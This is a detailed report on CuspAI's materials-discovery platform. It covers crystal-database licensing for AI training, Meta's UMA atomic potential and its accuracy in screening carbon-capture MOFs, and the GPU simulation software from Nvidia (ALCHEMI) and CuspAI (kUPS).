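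The CCDC has since reversed its position on training. Its current standard terms provide for AI licences by separate written agreement, but they are undated, so it is unclear whether the agreement with CuspAI led to the change. CuspAI presumably has such a licence. If its rights are fully exclusive, the CCDC would have to refuse the same permission to everyone else in CuspAI's field.

### What a university may do under the standard terms

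The table applies the CCDC's standard terms to what a university chemistry group that studies MOFs might want to do under an ordinary academic licence. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent items so that a computer can find similar ones quickly.

| What the group wants to do | May it? |
|---|---|
| Download structures and calculate their pore sizes with ordinary software | Yes |
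| Publish data from 100 CSD entries in a research paper | Yes, with credit; a larger number requires written consent |
| Train a small model to predict melting points | No |
| Fine-tune UMA on CSD structures | No |
| Create embeddings to search for similar crystals | No |
| Connect an AI assistant to the database so that it can look up structures | No |
| Give a chatbot a few structures and ask it to compare them | Yes, on certain conditions |
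| Let a partner company's staff use the data | No; the company needs its own licence |

Each AI use marked "no" is allowed if the CCDC agrees in writing. The CCDC defines an AI system as any software that processes content "using machine learning or similar techniques", so the ban would otherwise cover a student's small statistical model as well as large generative models. The CCDC makes no exception for academic work.

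The chatbot is possible because the CCDC allows "transient" use. Only authorised users may access the system, and it may keep the data only for as long as it needs to produce an answer, plus a reasonable period. If an outside company provides the chatbot, its contract must forbid it to train on the data and include suitable confidentiality and security commitments. The group also may not use the results to build a product that competes with the CCDC's. A university's business account with an AI company could meet these conditions, but a student's free personal account probably would not.

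However, the CCDC excludes embeddings from transient use, and it defines them to include vectors that a computer stores only briefly. A language model turns everything it reads into vectors as it works, so the exclusion, read literally, would cancel most of the permission. The CCDC probably means to stop people from building searchable copies of the database, and it could make this clear with a small change to the definition.

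Some universities may have more freedom than the table suggests. The CCDC's *Licence and Support Agreements* page describes these terms as typical and notes that individual agreements may differ. European Union law also gives research organisations the right to mine data for scientific research if they have lawful access to it, and a contract cannot override that right. Lawyers disagree about how far it covers training generative models. Industrial collaboration was already restricted before the current terms. The University of Sydney's *Cambridge Structural Database System Use Agreement* bars its researchers from using the CSD in joint projects with non-academic organisations without the CCDC's permission.

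### The case for an exclusive deal and the case against

The best argument for exclusivity is that it could help fund the checking of tens of thousands of new structures a year. Universities pay modest fees, and CuspAI could pay far more after its latest funding round. If the income keeps deposition free and subscriptions low, chemists who never use MIRA will benefit too.

Whether an exclusive licence is worth more to the CCDC than ordinary ones depends on the price, which is not public. The price would have to exceed the total income from the ordinary licences it replaces. If five companies would each pay £1 million for training rights, the CCDC should ask CuspAI for more than £5 million. Relying on one young company instead of five customers would also be a risk.

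The other argument for an exclusive contract is that one licensee is easier to supervise than twenty. If a licensee released its generative model, outsiders could sample from it and recover part of the database, which would make subscriptions harder to sell. But the CCDC could require several licensees to keep their models private and submit to audits, so the risk of leakage seems to justify strict contracts more than exclusive ones.

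The main objection is that researchers did the experiments behind the databases, often with public money, and gave the results away. Many had to deposit their structures in order to publish, and those who did so decades ago could not have expected one company to receive special rights to train AI on the collection. In its standard terms, the CCDC bases its claim on its "substantial investment" in obtaining, checking and presenting the data. That investment is a fair reason to charge for the curated database, but less obviously a reason to let one customer shut out the others.

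Exclusivity is also in tension with the two organisations' stated aims. FIZ Karlsruhe promises in its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, to offer data through "open and legally compliant platforms" and to make them reusable. The CCDC takes part in PSDI, a British project that aims to make trustworthy data readily available for AI research. A narrow agreement with CuspAI might be compatible with both aims, but one broad enough to prevent academics from training models would be much harder to defend.

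Crystallographers do not appear to have responded publicly to the deal, but they were already discussing access to data. Three months before the launch, a journal accepted an article by John Helliwell, a crystallographer at the University of Manchester. *Crystallography in Open Science and its open educational resources* (Helliwell, 2026) distinguishes data that are well organised and reusable from data that are open, meaning free of any paywall. Helliwell illustrates the difference with the CCDC's move to subscriptions. The article also credits the fully open Protein Data Bank with helping to make possible AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Helliwell does not argue that everything should be open at once, since early disclosure can prevent an inventor from getting a patent. But protecting discoverers in this way gives little reason to restrict structures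 that they have already published.

### What outsiders can use instead

The closest open substitute for the CSD is the Crystallography Open Database, a collection of roughly half a million measured structures that anyone can download in full and reuse. It covers organic, metal-organic and inorganic crystals, but it is much smaller than the CSD and less curated. Researchers can deposit their own files there as well. CuspAI probably cannot use its rights to prevent this, because the CCDC defines its data to exclude material it has not curated.

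For MOFs, the CCDC itself offers a partial alternative, the CSD MOF Collection. Its Creative Commons licence makes the data free for non-commercial research, which seems to allow universities to train models on it. Anyone who shares an adapted version must do so on the same terms, and it is unsettled whether a trained model counts as an adapted version. Companies need a paid licence.

For inorganic crystals, outsiders can use the Materials Project, a free database of calculated structures and properties. Many of its calculations started from ICSD structures, so some of the ICSD's experimental data is already public in altered form. The calculations include band gaps and energies that the ICSD lacks, but they have the usual errors of DFT. Kristin Persson, who directs the Materials Project, also advises CuspAI.

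Some journal articles are open to everyone too. The University of Fribourg's *Restrictions on the use of electronic resources with artificial intelligence tools* tells its researchers that they may train any AI tool on Wiley articles published under the permissive CC BY licence. They may use paywalled articles only with tools that do not learn from them. A university group could therefore combine the MOF collection with recipes from open articles and build a small version of what CuspAI is building. A commercial start-up would need to buy a licence from the CCDC to use the MOF collection, and that licence could not include training if CuspAI's rights are as broad as the company suggests.

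## Meta's model of atoms and the search for carbon-capture materials

MIRA's generative models are trained on the crystal databases to propose materials. MIRA then estimates how those materials would behave using potentials such as UMA, which Meta's research laboratory FAIR released in 2025, about a year before the Foundry's launch. By then, Meta and CuspAI were working together on solids that capture carbon dioxide from air.

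### From positions to forces

Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, describe a model that takes the same inputs as a DFT calculation: the element and position of each atom, the total electric charge and the spin, which reflects how many electrons are unpaired. The user also chooses which of several DFT methods the model should imitate. UMA returns the energy of the whole structure, *E*. The force on atom *i*, at position **r**ᵢ, follows from how the energy changes when that atom moves:

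**F**ᵢ = −∂*E*/∂**r**ᵢ

The minus sign makes the force point towards lower energy. If moving an atom 0.01 ångströms to the right lowers the energy by 0.002 electronvolts, the force on it is 0.2 electronvolts per ångström, to the right. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre.)

Some potentials save time by predicting the forces directly. Those forces may not correspond to any energy, so a simulated crystal can gain or lose energy for no physical reason. *MOFSimBench* (Kraß, Huang and Moosavi, 2025) tested two such models on relaxing crystals, a routine task that involves moving the atoms until the forces almost vanish. After 5,000 steps, one model had not finished relaxing 85% of its crystals, and the other had not finished 96%. The small and medium versions of UMA derive forces from the energy, but the large version, which Meta offers mainly as a proof of principle, doesn't.

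UMA starts with a list of numbers for each atom that depends on its element. It then updates each atom's list using information from atoms within 6 ångströms, four times in the small version and ten in the medium one, and converts the result into an energy. Repeated updates can carry information further than 6 ångströms through intermediate atoms, but not across a gap wider than that. If a gas molecule is 7 ångströms from the nearest wall of a pore, UMA predicts no force between them, although in reality there would be a weak one.

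### A large model that runs like a small one

A model that covers crystals, molecules and MOFs needs many parameters, or weights. But a simulation may call the model millions of times, so each call has to be cheap. Wood and colleagues reconcile the two with a "mixture of linear experts". In an ordinary layer, the network multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*. UMA has several tables, called experts, and blends them:

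*y* = Σₖ αₖ*W*ₖ*x*

The shares αₖ add up to 1. They depend on the elements present, the charge, the spin and the chosen DFT method, but not on where the atoms are. None of these changes during a normal simulation, so the program can blend the tables into one at the start and use that throughout. For example, if two experts have one weight each, 2 and 4, and shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the blended weight is 2.6. An input of 10 then gives 26, the same result as running both experts and mixing their answers.

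Many chatbots also use a mixture of experts, but they send each piece of text to only a few of them. UMA keeps the same blend of experts throughout a simulation, because switching abruptly partway through would make the energy jump.

The speeds below are for 1,000 atoms on one Nvidia H100 processor. Meta released UMA-S-1.2 in 2026 with faster code, which also speeds up the older small version.

| Version | Total parameters | Active parameters | Steps per second |
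|---|---|---|---|
| UMA-S | 150 million | 6 million | 16 |
| UMA-S-1.2 | 290 million | 6 million | 24 |
| UMA-M | 1.4 billion | 50 million | 3 |
| UMA-L | 700 million | 700 million | 1.6 |

At 16 steps per second, a day of computing simulates about 1.4 nanoseconds. That is long enough to show a gas molecule moving within a pore, but far too short to show a MOF forming or decaying.

### Training data and licence

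Wood and colleagues combined five sets of DFT calculations:

| Dataset | Contents | Examples (millions) | Average number of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMat24 | Inorganic materials | 100.8 | 19 |
| OMol25 | Molecules | 75.9 | 52 |
| OC20, extended | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 229.1 | 77 |
| OMC25 | Crystals made of organic molecules | 24.9 | 130 |
| ODAC25, in part | Gases in MOFs | 28.5 | 178 |

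The total is 459 million. The released versions use more molecules, because OMol25 was still incomplete when training began. Training the medium version took 128 Nvidia H200 processors for two weeks and then 256 for another two, or nearly 15 years of work for a single processor. A Foundry member that uses UMA doesn't have to repeat this training or the DFT calculations.

The five datasets use different DFT methods, which give different energies for the same atoms, so the user has to choose one. The method for molecules is more accurate than the one for MOFs but takes more computation. The MOF method is a common approximation called PBE, with a correction for weak attractions, so UMA's predictions for MOFs reproduce PBE's errors.

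Meta has published the code and the training data. Its licence for the trained weights allows commercial use, but with "some geographic and acceptable use restrictions". Meta's use of the term "open source" in its statement for the Foundry is therefore a slight overstatement. A company would need to check whether the restrictions affect its laboratories.

### How accurate UMA is

Wood and colleagues compared UMA with models that specialise in one kind of material. The F1 score in the table accounts for both missed materials and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

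| Test | UMA-S-1.2 | UMA-M-1.1 | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out stable crystals (F1 score) | 0.921 | 0.929 | 0.925 |
| Thermal conductivity (error score, lower is better) | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.170 |
| Finding the strongest binding on a catalyst | 66% | 72% | 61% |
| Energy of molecular crystals (error, kJ per mole) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Gas binding in unfamiliar MOFs (error, kJ per mole) | 29 | 28 | 30 |

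For the first two tests, the researchers trained UMA further on data that matched the tests' DFT settings. The 2026 version improved most clearly on thermal conductivity, the result that would interest the imaginary chipmaker. UMA is weakest on MOFs, where its error of 28 or 29 kilojoules per mole is about three times the level that Wood and colleagues consider useful in practice, roughly 10. The 2026 version does slightly worse on MOFs than the small model it replaced.

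That test deliberately uses MOFs unlike those in the training data. *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (Sriram, Brabson and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error of 10.6 for the small version of UMA on a different test set, and 7.4 for a specialised model trained on more of the MOF data. UMA's error is therefore likely to be about 10 for familiar kinds of MOF and considerably higher for unfamiliar ones.

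### Ranking a carbon-capture material

To rank MOFs for carbon capture, a program relaxes the empty framework, places a carbon dioxide molecule in many different positions and relaxes each arrangement. It keeps the one with the lowest energy and does the subtraction described in the first section, which gives the adsorption energy:

*E*(adsorption) = *E*(framework with CO₂) − *E*(empty framework) − *E*(free CO₂)

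Here are three invented MOFs, with the free molecule at −22.95 electronvolts. One electronvolt per molecule equals 96.5 kilojoules per mole.

| MOF | With CO₂ (eV) | Empty (eV) | Adsorption energy (eV) | Heat of binding (kJ per mole) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1,523.31 | −1,500.00 | −0.36 | 35 |
| B | −1,843.47 | −1,820.00 | −0.52 | 50 |
| C | −1,283.62 | −1,260.00 | −0.67 | 65 |

MOF B is the best candidate because its heat of binding matches the target of 50. The adsorption energy is a difference between large numbers, and for B it is only 0.03% of the total. The method works because most errors in the framework's energy appear in both calculations and cancel.

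The remaining errors can still change the ranking. With an error of 10.6, A could come out at about 46 and C at about 54, and both would look nearly as good as B. With an error of 28, A could even appear to bind the gas more strongly than C. Researchers could still safely use UMA to reject a MOF that barely binds carbon dioxide, so its best use is to shorten the list before DFT calculations and laboratory tests.

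### Why humid air is harder

At 25 °C and 50% relative humidity, air contains about 40 water molecules for every molecule of carbon dioxide. Water is also strongly polar, with a positive and a negative side, and it tends to stick to the same places as carbon dioxide. These include open metal sites, where a metal atom in the framework has room to bind another molecule.

The Langmuir model from the first section can include water. If *c* is *KP* for carbon dioxide and *w* is *KP* for water, the share of sites that hold carbon dioxide is *c*/(1 + *c* + *w*). In dry air, B is half full, so *c* = 1. If water binds to it equally strongly, *w* is 40 and the share falls to 1/42, or 2.4%. To keep 45% of the sites for carbon dioxide, *K* for water must be about 180 times smaller than *K* for carbon dioxide, which corresponds to a heat of binding about 13 kilojoules per mole lower. UMA's typical error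 for a single gas is nearly that large, so unless its errors for the two gases cancel, it could easily predict that a MOF stays dry when it actually fills with water.

Water is a bigger problem in practice than the model suggests, because its molecules also bind to each other and form clusters in the pores. Sriram and colleagues did not try to predict how much gas a MOF takes up from humid air, partly because simulations tend to get stuck in these clusters. Drying the air first would help, but it takes energy.

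Chemists often add amines, nitrogen-containing groups that attract carbon dioxide. In the calculations of Sriram and colleagues, amines strengthened the binding of carbon dioxide and water by about the same amount, so amines alone did not solve the problem. This result is tentative, since the program didn't always place the gas near the amines. The best compromise also depends on the climate, and Georgia Tech points out that a plant in Texas needs a different design from one in Iceland.

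### Meta's work with Georgia Tech and CuspAI

Meta's FAIR lab and Georgia Tech began the collaboration without CuspAI. According to Meta, FAIR's researchers wanted to apply machine learning to climate change, chose direct air capture and went to Georgia Tech for expertise in the chemistry. *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery* (Sriram, Choi et al., 2023) presented their first dataset, which contained more than 38 million DFT calculations on over 8,400 MOFs holding carbon dioxide, water or both.

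CuspAI announced a partnership with Meta along with its seed round in June 2024. According to Data Phoenix, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said he looked forward to speeding up the Open DAC project with CuspAI's help. The main public result is the 2025 dataset, ODAC25, which adds nitrogen and oxygen. Reports of its size vary. Sriram and colleagues give nearly 60 million calculations, a version of their paper under another title gives nearly 70 million, and ESG News' *Meta, Georgia Tech, and Cusp AI Launch AI-Powered Dataset* gives more than 100 million "data points".

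The three joint first authors come from Meta and Georgia Tech, which seem to have led the work. Five of the 16 authors, including Welling, were at CuspAI. The company's clearest contribution was its generative model of MOFs, which produced 53,000 candidate structures. The dataset includes 460 of them, about 3% of its MOFs. These 460 have larger pores and lower densities than the experimental structures, so they extend the range of the data. But UMA's original training data did not include them, because Wood and colleagues used only the part of ODAC25 that overlaps with the 2023 dataset.

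The most useful finding was a mistake in the earlier energies. When a gas molecule enters a MOF, the framework shifts slightly and sometimes settles into a more stable shape that the calculation for the empty framework had missed. The subtraction then wrongly includes the energy released by this shift in the gas's heat of binding. If the lowest energy of B's empty framework were really −1,820.10 electronvolts instead of −1,820.00, its heat of binding would drop from 50 to about 41 kilojoules per mole. Correcting for this effect weakened the binding in the 2023 data by a median of more than 0.1 electronvolts, or about 10 kilojoules per mole. Some MOFs must therefore have looked more promising in 2023 than they were.

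Flexibility also matters in MOF screening, which usually treats the frameworks as rigid for simplicity. In a sample of 976 arrangements, letting the framework move changed the adsorption energy by more than 5 kilojoules per mole in about one case in six.

Open DAC has produced data, models and lists of MOFs for further study. Meta and CuspAI do not appear to have announced a material from the project that captures carbon dioxide in a laboratory. Meta has a separate collaboration on air capture with Numat, a company that works with MOFs industrially. Numat's experiments could help check the models' predictions.

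### Tests against other potentials and experiments

Most of UMA's published scores measure agreement with DFT. Sriram and colleagues also compared UMA with laboratory measurements of the Henry coefficient, which is how fast a material's uptake of a gas rises with pressure when the pressure is very low. To calculate the coefficient, a program inserts a gas molecule at many random positions and averages *e*^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the interaction energy, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, a position with an energy of −0.52 electronvolts has about 600 million times the weight of one in empty space, so the strongest binding sites dominate the average.

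For carbon dioxide, the medium version of UMA was off by an average of 0.0145 electronvolts, or a factor of about 1.8 in the coefficient at room temperature. Results from different laboratories differ by about as much. The Universal Force Field (UFF), a set of simple formulas from 1992 that is still widely used by chemists, had twice the error. For nitrogen, which UMA had not trained on, UFF was more accurate. The comparison covered only a few well-known MOFs that bind gases weakly, so it is encouraging but gives little indication of how UMA would perform on unusual frameworks or in humid air.

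*MOFSimBench*, a broader independent test by Kraß and colleagues at the universities of Tübingen and Toronto, compared 21 machine-learned potentials but did not include UMA. The most similar model tested was eSEN-OAM, an earlier Meta model whose architecture UMA builds on. It relaxed 89 of 100 porous crystals to within 10% of the volume that DFT gives, compared with 62 for a version of UFF adapted to MOFs. It also predicted the binding of carbon dioxide and water in 26 MOFs more accurately than both UFF and a potential specially trained for air capture. However, its errors in stiffness averaged 22%, and the best models differed from task to task. The results suggest that UMA's general approach is sound, but they do not show how well UMA itself performs.

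*Towards Accurate and Scalable High-throughput MOF Adsorption Screening* (Bonakala, Wahiduzzaman and colleagues, 2025) tested how such a potential fits into a real search. The researchers wanted MOFs that remove ethylene, the gas that ripens fruit, from humid air. They used UFF and their own judgement to cut 1,881 MOFs to 88, then used PFP, a commercial machine-learned potential, to cut these to seven. UFF and PFP agreed to within about 5 kilojoules per mole for most of the 88, so UFF, which needs less computation, was a good first filter. But letting the framework flex changed the affinity for ethylene by up to 20 kilojoules per mole. Two of the researchers work for Matlantis, whose platform runs PFP, so this test is less independent than *MOFSimBench*.

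The most serious challenge to UMA came in August 2026. Jaffrelot Inizan, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *uMOF*, trained two new potentials on 85,524 DFT calculations of MOFs, about a thousandth of the data behind the version of UMA they tested. Their models cut the error in the heat of binding by more than 80%, to within the uncertainty of the experiments. They credit two choices:

- A better form of DFT. It describes the weak attractions between gas and framework more accurately than PBE does.
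- Atoms in motion. The training data included snapshots of MOFs vibrating at realistic temperatures. Removing 1,146 of these, 1.7% of the training data, raised the final error in the forces by about 25%.

The developers of the winning models made this comparison, so it would be good for an outside group to repeat it. One of the developers, Kristin Persson, advises CuspAI, but that gives her no obvious reason to criticise a model the Foundry relies on. If the result holds, enlarging the PBE dataset would help carbon-capture research less than recalculating a small part of it with a better method. CuspAI could do this itself and train UMA further on the results, or use the new models, which are also public. CuspAI does not appear to have said which UMA version MIRA runs, or whether it has already improved the model.

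### What Meta has promised the Foundry

Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, calls Meta and CuspAI "longstanding partners" in a statement on CuspAI's website. He says Meta's open models will help more teams solve hard problems "more precisely and more quickly than before". He doesn't mention money, staff, private data or early access to new models. Meta's only announced contribution is therefore its open models, which any company could already download, subject to the licence.

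Foundry members can download UMA themselves, so any further benefit would have to come from CuspAI, which connects the model to its own generators and simulation software and to the laboratories. Meta may be doing more in private, for example by helping CuspAI adapt UMA to particular materials. This would be easy to arrange, since the two teams have written papers together. But CuspAI's competitors can start from the same model, and Meta has not publicly promised to reserve its next one for the Foundry.

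## Nvidia's computing and the simulation software

A model such as UMA predicts the forces on atoms, but another program has to move the atoms, add gas molecules and record what happens. CuspAI wrote kUPS to do this, and Nvidia offers a set of tools called ALCHEMI that has some of the same functions. Both get most of their speed from graphics processors (GPUs), the chips Nvidia is best known for.

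### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia "will provide the compute infrastructure", according to the launch release that North American Clean Energy carried. Cozier and Verdict repeat this without adding to it. Neither Nvidia nor CuspAI appears to have published how many processors the Foundry will get, what CuspAI will pay or how long the arrangement will last.

"Provide" could mean that Nvidia gives the computing away, sells it at a discount, or arranges for a cloud company to rent it to CuspAI at the normal price. Nvidia has some reason to be generous, because it owns shares in CuspAI and gains if dozens of industrial companies get used to designing materials on its chips.

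### Why screening suits graphics processors

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on different numbers at once. Simulating one small crystal uses only a few of them. The program can use the rest to simulate other crystals at the same time, but not to compute later steps of the same simulation, because each step starts from the positions that the previous step produced. Simulating many crystals at once works well for screening, since each candidate can be simulated independently.

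Suppose one step takes 10 milliseconds whether the GPU holds one crystal or 200, and each crystal needs 500 steps. Running all 200 crystals in a single batch then takes 5 seconds, compared with 1,000 seconds one at a time. Once the GPU is full, adding more crystals lengthens each step and the advantage stops growing.

Mat3ra, a cloud materials-simulation company, measured the effect in November 2026 using ALCHEMI and MACE, another machine-learned potential. One Nvidia H100 GPU relaxed 4,000 crystals in about three minutes, compared with nearly three hours when it relaxed them one at a time. At those rates, the 2 million structures in the chipmaker example would take about 25 hours instead of two months. These figures are a rough guide, because Mat3ra ran each case only once and Nvidia employees wrote the accompanying blog post. MOFs would gain less, because a crystal with hundreds of atoms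 already uses more of the GPU's capacity by itself.

If one processor can do the first round of screening in about a day, that round does not need much donated computing. Training the generative models and running DFT on the materials that pass probably need much more.

Batching does not help much if the GPU keeps waiting for the rest of the computer. In many older programs, the GPU calculates the forces while the CPU does everything else, and data travels between the two at every step. *PLUMED-JAX* (2026) compared a program of this kind with one that runs the whole simulation on the GPU. The older kind simulated 2.59 nanoseconds of lithium per day, and the GPU-only program simulated 14.8, nearly six times as much.

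### ALCHEMI's three layers

ALCHEMI stands for AI Lab for Chemistry and Materials Innovation. In spite of the name, it is software. Nvidia announced it in November 2024 and has released it in three layers:

| Layer | What it contains | Intended users | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit-Ops | Basic operations, such as finding each atom's neighbours | Developers | December 2025 |
| Toolkit | Building blocks for relaxing structures and moving atoms | Developers | April 2026 |
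| NIM microservices | Complete programs that a company can install and run | Researchers | March 2026 |

Potentials such as UMA need a list of each atom's neighbours, meaning the atoms within a fixed distance of it. A simple program checks every pair, which for 1,000 atoms means calculating almost 500,000 distances. A faster method divides the space into cells and compares each atom only with those in its own cell and the adjacent ones. The work then grows in proportion to the number of atoms instead of its square. Nvidia provides both methods in Toolkit-Ops, in versions that handle many materials at once.

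Toolkit-Ops also calculates electrical forces and weak attractions over longer distances. A developer could in principle add these beyond 6 ångströms, where UMA predicts no direct force. But UMA's training data for MOFs already include a correction for weak attractions, so adding Nvidia's correction at all distances would count the attractions between nearby atoms twice.

The two microservices released in March relax structures and simulate how atoms move. Nvidia planned a third for VASP, a widely used DFT program. Nvidia's *From Materials Simulation to Experimental Astronomy* reports that running several VASP calculations on one GPU tripled the speed of relaxation. The gain is useful but far smaller than Mat3ra's, so DFT is likely to remain the slow part of a search.

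Nvidia has also tested whether an AI agent can write the simulations, which is close to what MIRA has to do. In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) described 45 simulation programs that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote with the Toolkit for three standard problems, including how oxygen sticks to copper. All the programs gave results that agreed with established references, but these problems had known answers, and Foundry members will ask about materials that nobody has measured. The agents also did not check whether a task made physical sense, and Nvidia still recommends comparing the results with experiments or DFT.

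### How kUPS builds a simulation

kUPS is a toolkit written for JAX, a programming library that compiles a whole calculation for GPU. CuspAI's *Propagators* explains its central idea. Every operation is a "propagator", a function with the same form:

(key, state) → new state

The state holds everything about the simulation at one moment, such as the positions and velocities of the atoms. The key is a number from which the program generates any random numbers it needs. An operation makes no hidden changes, so its output can go straight into the next one.

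The most basic combination is an integrator, which moves atoms according to the forces on them. Take an atom of mass 1 on a spring that pulls it towards zero with a force equal to its distance. It starts at position 1, at rest, and the time step is 0.1. The integrator has four parts:

1. Change the velocity for half a step. The force is −1, so the velocity becomes −0.05.
2. Move the atom for a full step. Its position becomes 0.995.
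3. Calculate the new force, −0.995. In a real material, this is where UMA comes in.
4. Change the velocity for the other half step. It becomes −0.09975.

The exact answers are 0.995004 and −0.09983, so the method is already accurate with a fairly long step.

This integrator keeps the total energy nearly constant, whereas a material in a laboratory exchanges heat with its surroundings. A thermostat imitates this. kUPS splits the move in part 2 into two halves and puts a random operation between them:

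*v*(new) = *av* + √(1 − *a*²) *sξ*

Here *v* is the velocity, *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that velocity is kept, *s* is the typical thermal speed at the chosen temperature, and *ξ* is a random number generated from the key. With *a* = 0.9, *s* = 1 and *ξ* = 0.5, a velocity of −0.05 becomes 0.17. The other operations do not change, so a programmer can test the thermostat separately.

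Monte Carlo moves work differently. They propose a random change and accept or reject it, without following the atoms through time. To simulate adsorption, kUPS moves and rotates gas molecules and also inserts and deletes them. The standard rule accepts an insertion with this probability, or always if the result is above 1:

*PV*/((*N* + 1)*kT*) × *e*^(−Δ*E*/*kT*)

*P* is the gas pressure, *V* the volume of the simulated box, *N* the number of molecules already inside and Δ*E* the change in energy. (At high pressure, *P* needs a correction, which kUPS calculates.) For carbon dioxide from ordinary air and an empty MOF in a box 3 nanometres across, at 25 °C, the program accepts about one insertion in 4,000 in the middle of a large pore, where the energy hardly changes. It accepts every insertion at a site that binds the gas with 50 kilojoules per mole, and almost none where the molecule overlaps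 the framework. Deletions follow the reverse rule. After many attempts, the average number of molecules settles at a steady value, which is the predicted uptake.

Because all these operations have the same form, a researcher could combine them in one program:

1. Run the integrator and thermostat 100 times, so that the gas and the framework both move.
2. Choose at random between moving, rotating, inserting and deleting a molecule, and accept or reject the change.
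3. Record how many molecules are inside, then start again.

kUPS includes ready-made operations for the repetition and the random choice. Such a program would let a MOF flex as it fills with gas, which matters because rigid frameworks can give the wrong binding energy. The researcher would still have to get the physics right, for example by giving each inserted molecule a suitable velocity. CuspAI's ready-made adsorption program is simpler. According to CuspAI's *Packaged Simulations*, it uses rigid gas molecules and classical formulas for the forces instead of a machine-learned potential.

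CuspAI also claims that the same key and state give the same output on any hardware. Using a key makes random choices much easier to reproduce, but the claim is probably too strong in general, because different processors can round numbers slightly differently and those differences grow over a long simulation of moving atoms.

### How kUPS puts many materials in one batch

The usual way to run a batch in JAX requires every simulation to have the same number of atoms. A batch with one MOF of 100 atoms and another of 400 would need 800 rows, 300 of them empty. kUPS instead puts all the atoms in one table, which needs only 500 rows for the same batch. Each atom has a label for its material, and a second table holds facts about each material, such as the size of its repeating box. CuspAI's *Tables* compares this to a relational database, in which one table refers to entries in another.

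With two invented MOFs, A and B, part of the table might look like this:

| Row | Atom | Material | Box edge (looked up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zinc | A | 2.6 nm |
| 1 | Oxygen | A | 2.6 nm |
| 2 | Copper | B | 1.9 nm |
| 3 | Carbon | B | 1.9 nm |
| 4 | Spare | None | None |

kUPS stores each box size only once, in the second table. When it merges two batches, it renumbers the labels so that every atom still points to the right material. The GPU can then update all the rows together without mixing up A and B. In a Monte Carlo simulation, kUPS can accept a new molecule in A and reject one in B during the same step.

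kUPS keeps spare rows in its tables because JAX compiles a program for tables of a fixed size and would have to recompile it whenever an inserted molecule made a table longer. kUPS writes new molecules into the spare rows and marks rows as empty when it deletes molecules. If another fixed-size part, such as a list of neighbours, is too small, kUPS enlarges it and repeats the step. Most of these adjustments happen during a warm-up period.

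Meta wrote UMA for PyTorch, another programming library, but a converter called Tojax can translate PyTorch models into JAX without retraining them. CuspAI has published translated versions of UMA, MACE and a third potential, Orb. Its UMA example uses UMA-S-1.2, the small version from 2026. This suggests MIRA might run that version, though CuspAI could use something else internally.

### CuspAI's two speed tests

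CuspAI has reported two benchmarks for kUPS on a single Nvidia L4, a small data-centre GPU. In molecular dynamics, the step-by-step simulation of moving atoms, kUPS had 1.8 times the throughput of ASE, a popular Python package. In simulations of carbon dioxide adsorption, it had 49 times the throughput of RASPA, a standard Monte Carlo program for porous materials, but RASPA ran on a single CPU core.

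The smaller number may be more informative. If ASE and kUPS both ran the same potential on the L4, most of the work was the same, and kUPS could save time only on the rest. A speed-up of 1.8 would mean that it cut ASE's running time by about 44%. ASE normally handles one structure at a time, so a fairer test would compare kUPS with a program designed for GPUs, such as the ALCHEMI Toolkit or TorchSim, an open-source program that also runs thousands of simulations together. LAMMPS, an established molecular dynamics program, can run PyTorch potentials on GPUs too. The test should also run several simulations at once on the GPU with each competing program. *PLUMED-JAX* found that this helped the older type of program, because one simulation could use the GPU while another used the CPU.

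The figure of 49 compares a whole GPU with a single CPU core. Adsorption simulations of different MOFs are independent, so a 64-core server can run 64 copies of RASPA at once. If the copies did not slow one another down, the server would do about 1.3 times as much work as kUPS on the L4. In practice they would slow down somewhat, so the two might be about equally fast.

Cost would be a better basis for comparison. At hypothetical prices of £1 an hour for a machine with an L4 and £1.50 for a 32-core server, kUPS would do the work of 49 core-hours per pound and the server would do 21. kUPS would therefore do 2.3 times as much work per pound, so its cost advantage could be much smaller than 49 times. A comparison with gRASPA, a GPU version of RASPA, would be even more direct.

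How the program divides its Monte Carlo steps among simulations also matters, because each simulation must settle before its results count. If settling takes 10,000 steps, it uses 1% of a single million-step simulation, but half of each of 50 simulations of 20,000 steps. This is no disadvantage when the 50 simulations are of different MOFs, since each would have to settle anyway. A good test would therefore measure the computing time needed to predict the uptake of perhaps 1,000 different MOFs, all to the same precision.

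An earlier simulator built on JAX, described in *JAX, M.D.* (2019), matched the speed of two established programs on small systems but was about 2.4 times slower on larger ones. JAX and GPUs have changed a lot since then. CuspAI's *Handbook* claims that compiling each step as a whole makes kUPS about as fast per step as traditional simulators, but it also says that a program written by hand for one task may be faster.

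### How closely kUPS and ALCHEMI are connected

CuspAI and Nvidia do not appear to have released a version of kUPS that uses ALCHEMI. CuspAI's documentation for kUPS describes its own neighbour lists and simulation methods but does not mention Nvidia's toolkit. Nvidia has named several other partners in its posts, including TorchSim, the cooling-materials company Orbital and the Japanese simulation company Matlantis. CuspAI is not mentioned in the titles or summaries in Nvidia's *ALCHEMI* list of technical posts, which runs to 29 October 2026.

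The ALCHEMI Toolkit went from version 0.1.0 in April to 0.2.0 by August and 0.3.0 by November. On 16 November, Nvidia (2026) presented cuPotential, a separate library for speeding up molecular dynamics. The companies have had several chances to announce a connection with kUPS and have not done so, though they may be working on one privately.

The Toolkit is built around PyTorch, so it would not fit easily into kUPS. Toolkit-Ops is a more likely starting point because Nvidia announced JAX support for it in April, in *Building Custom Atomistic Simulation Workflows for Chemistry and Materials Science*. CuspAI could, for example, use Nvidia's method of finding neighbours and leave the rest of kUPS unchanged. The time saved would depend on how long kUPS now spends finding neighbours, which CuspAI has not published.

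### What competitors can use

Most of this software is open to companies outside the Foundry:

| Tool | Can a competitor use it? |
|---|---|
| kUPS | Yes, including commercially, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Translated MACE and Orb | Yes, under the permissive MIT and Apache licences |
| Translated UMA | Yes, after requesting access and accepting Meta's licence |
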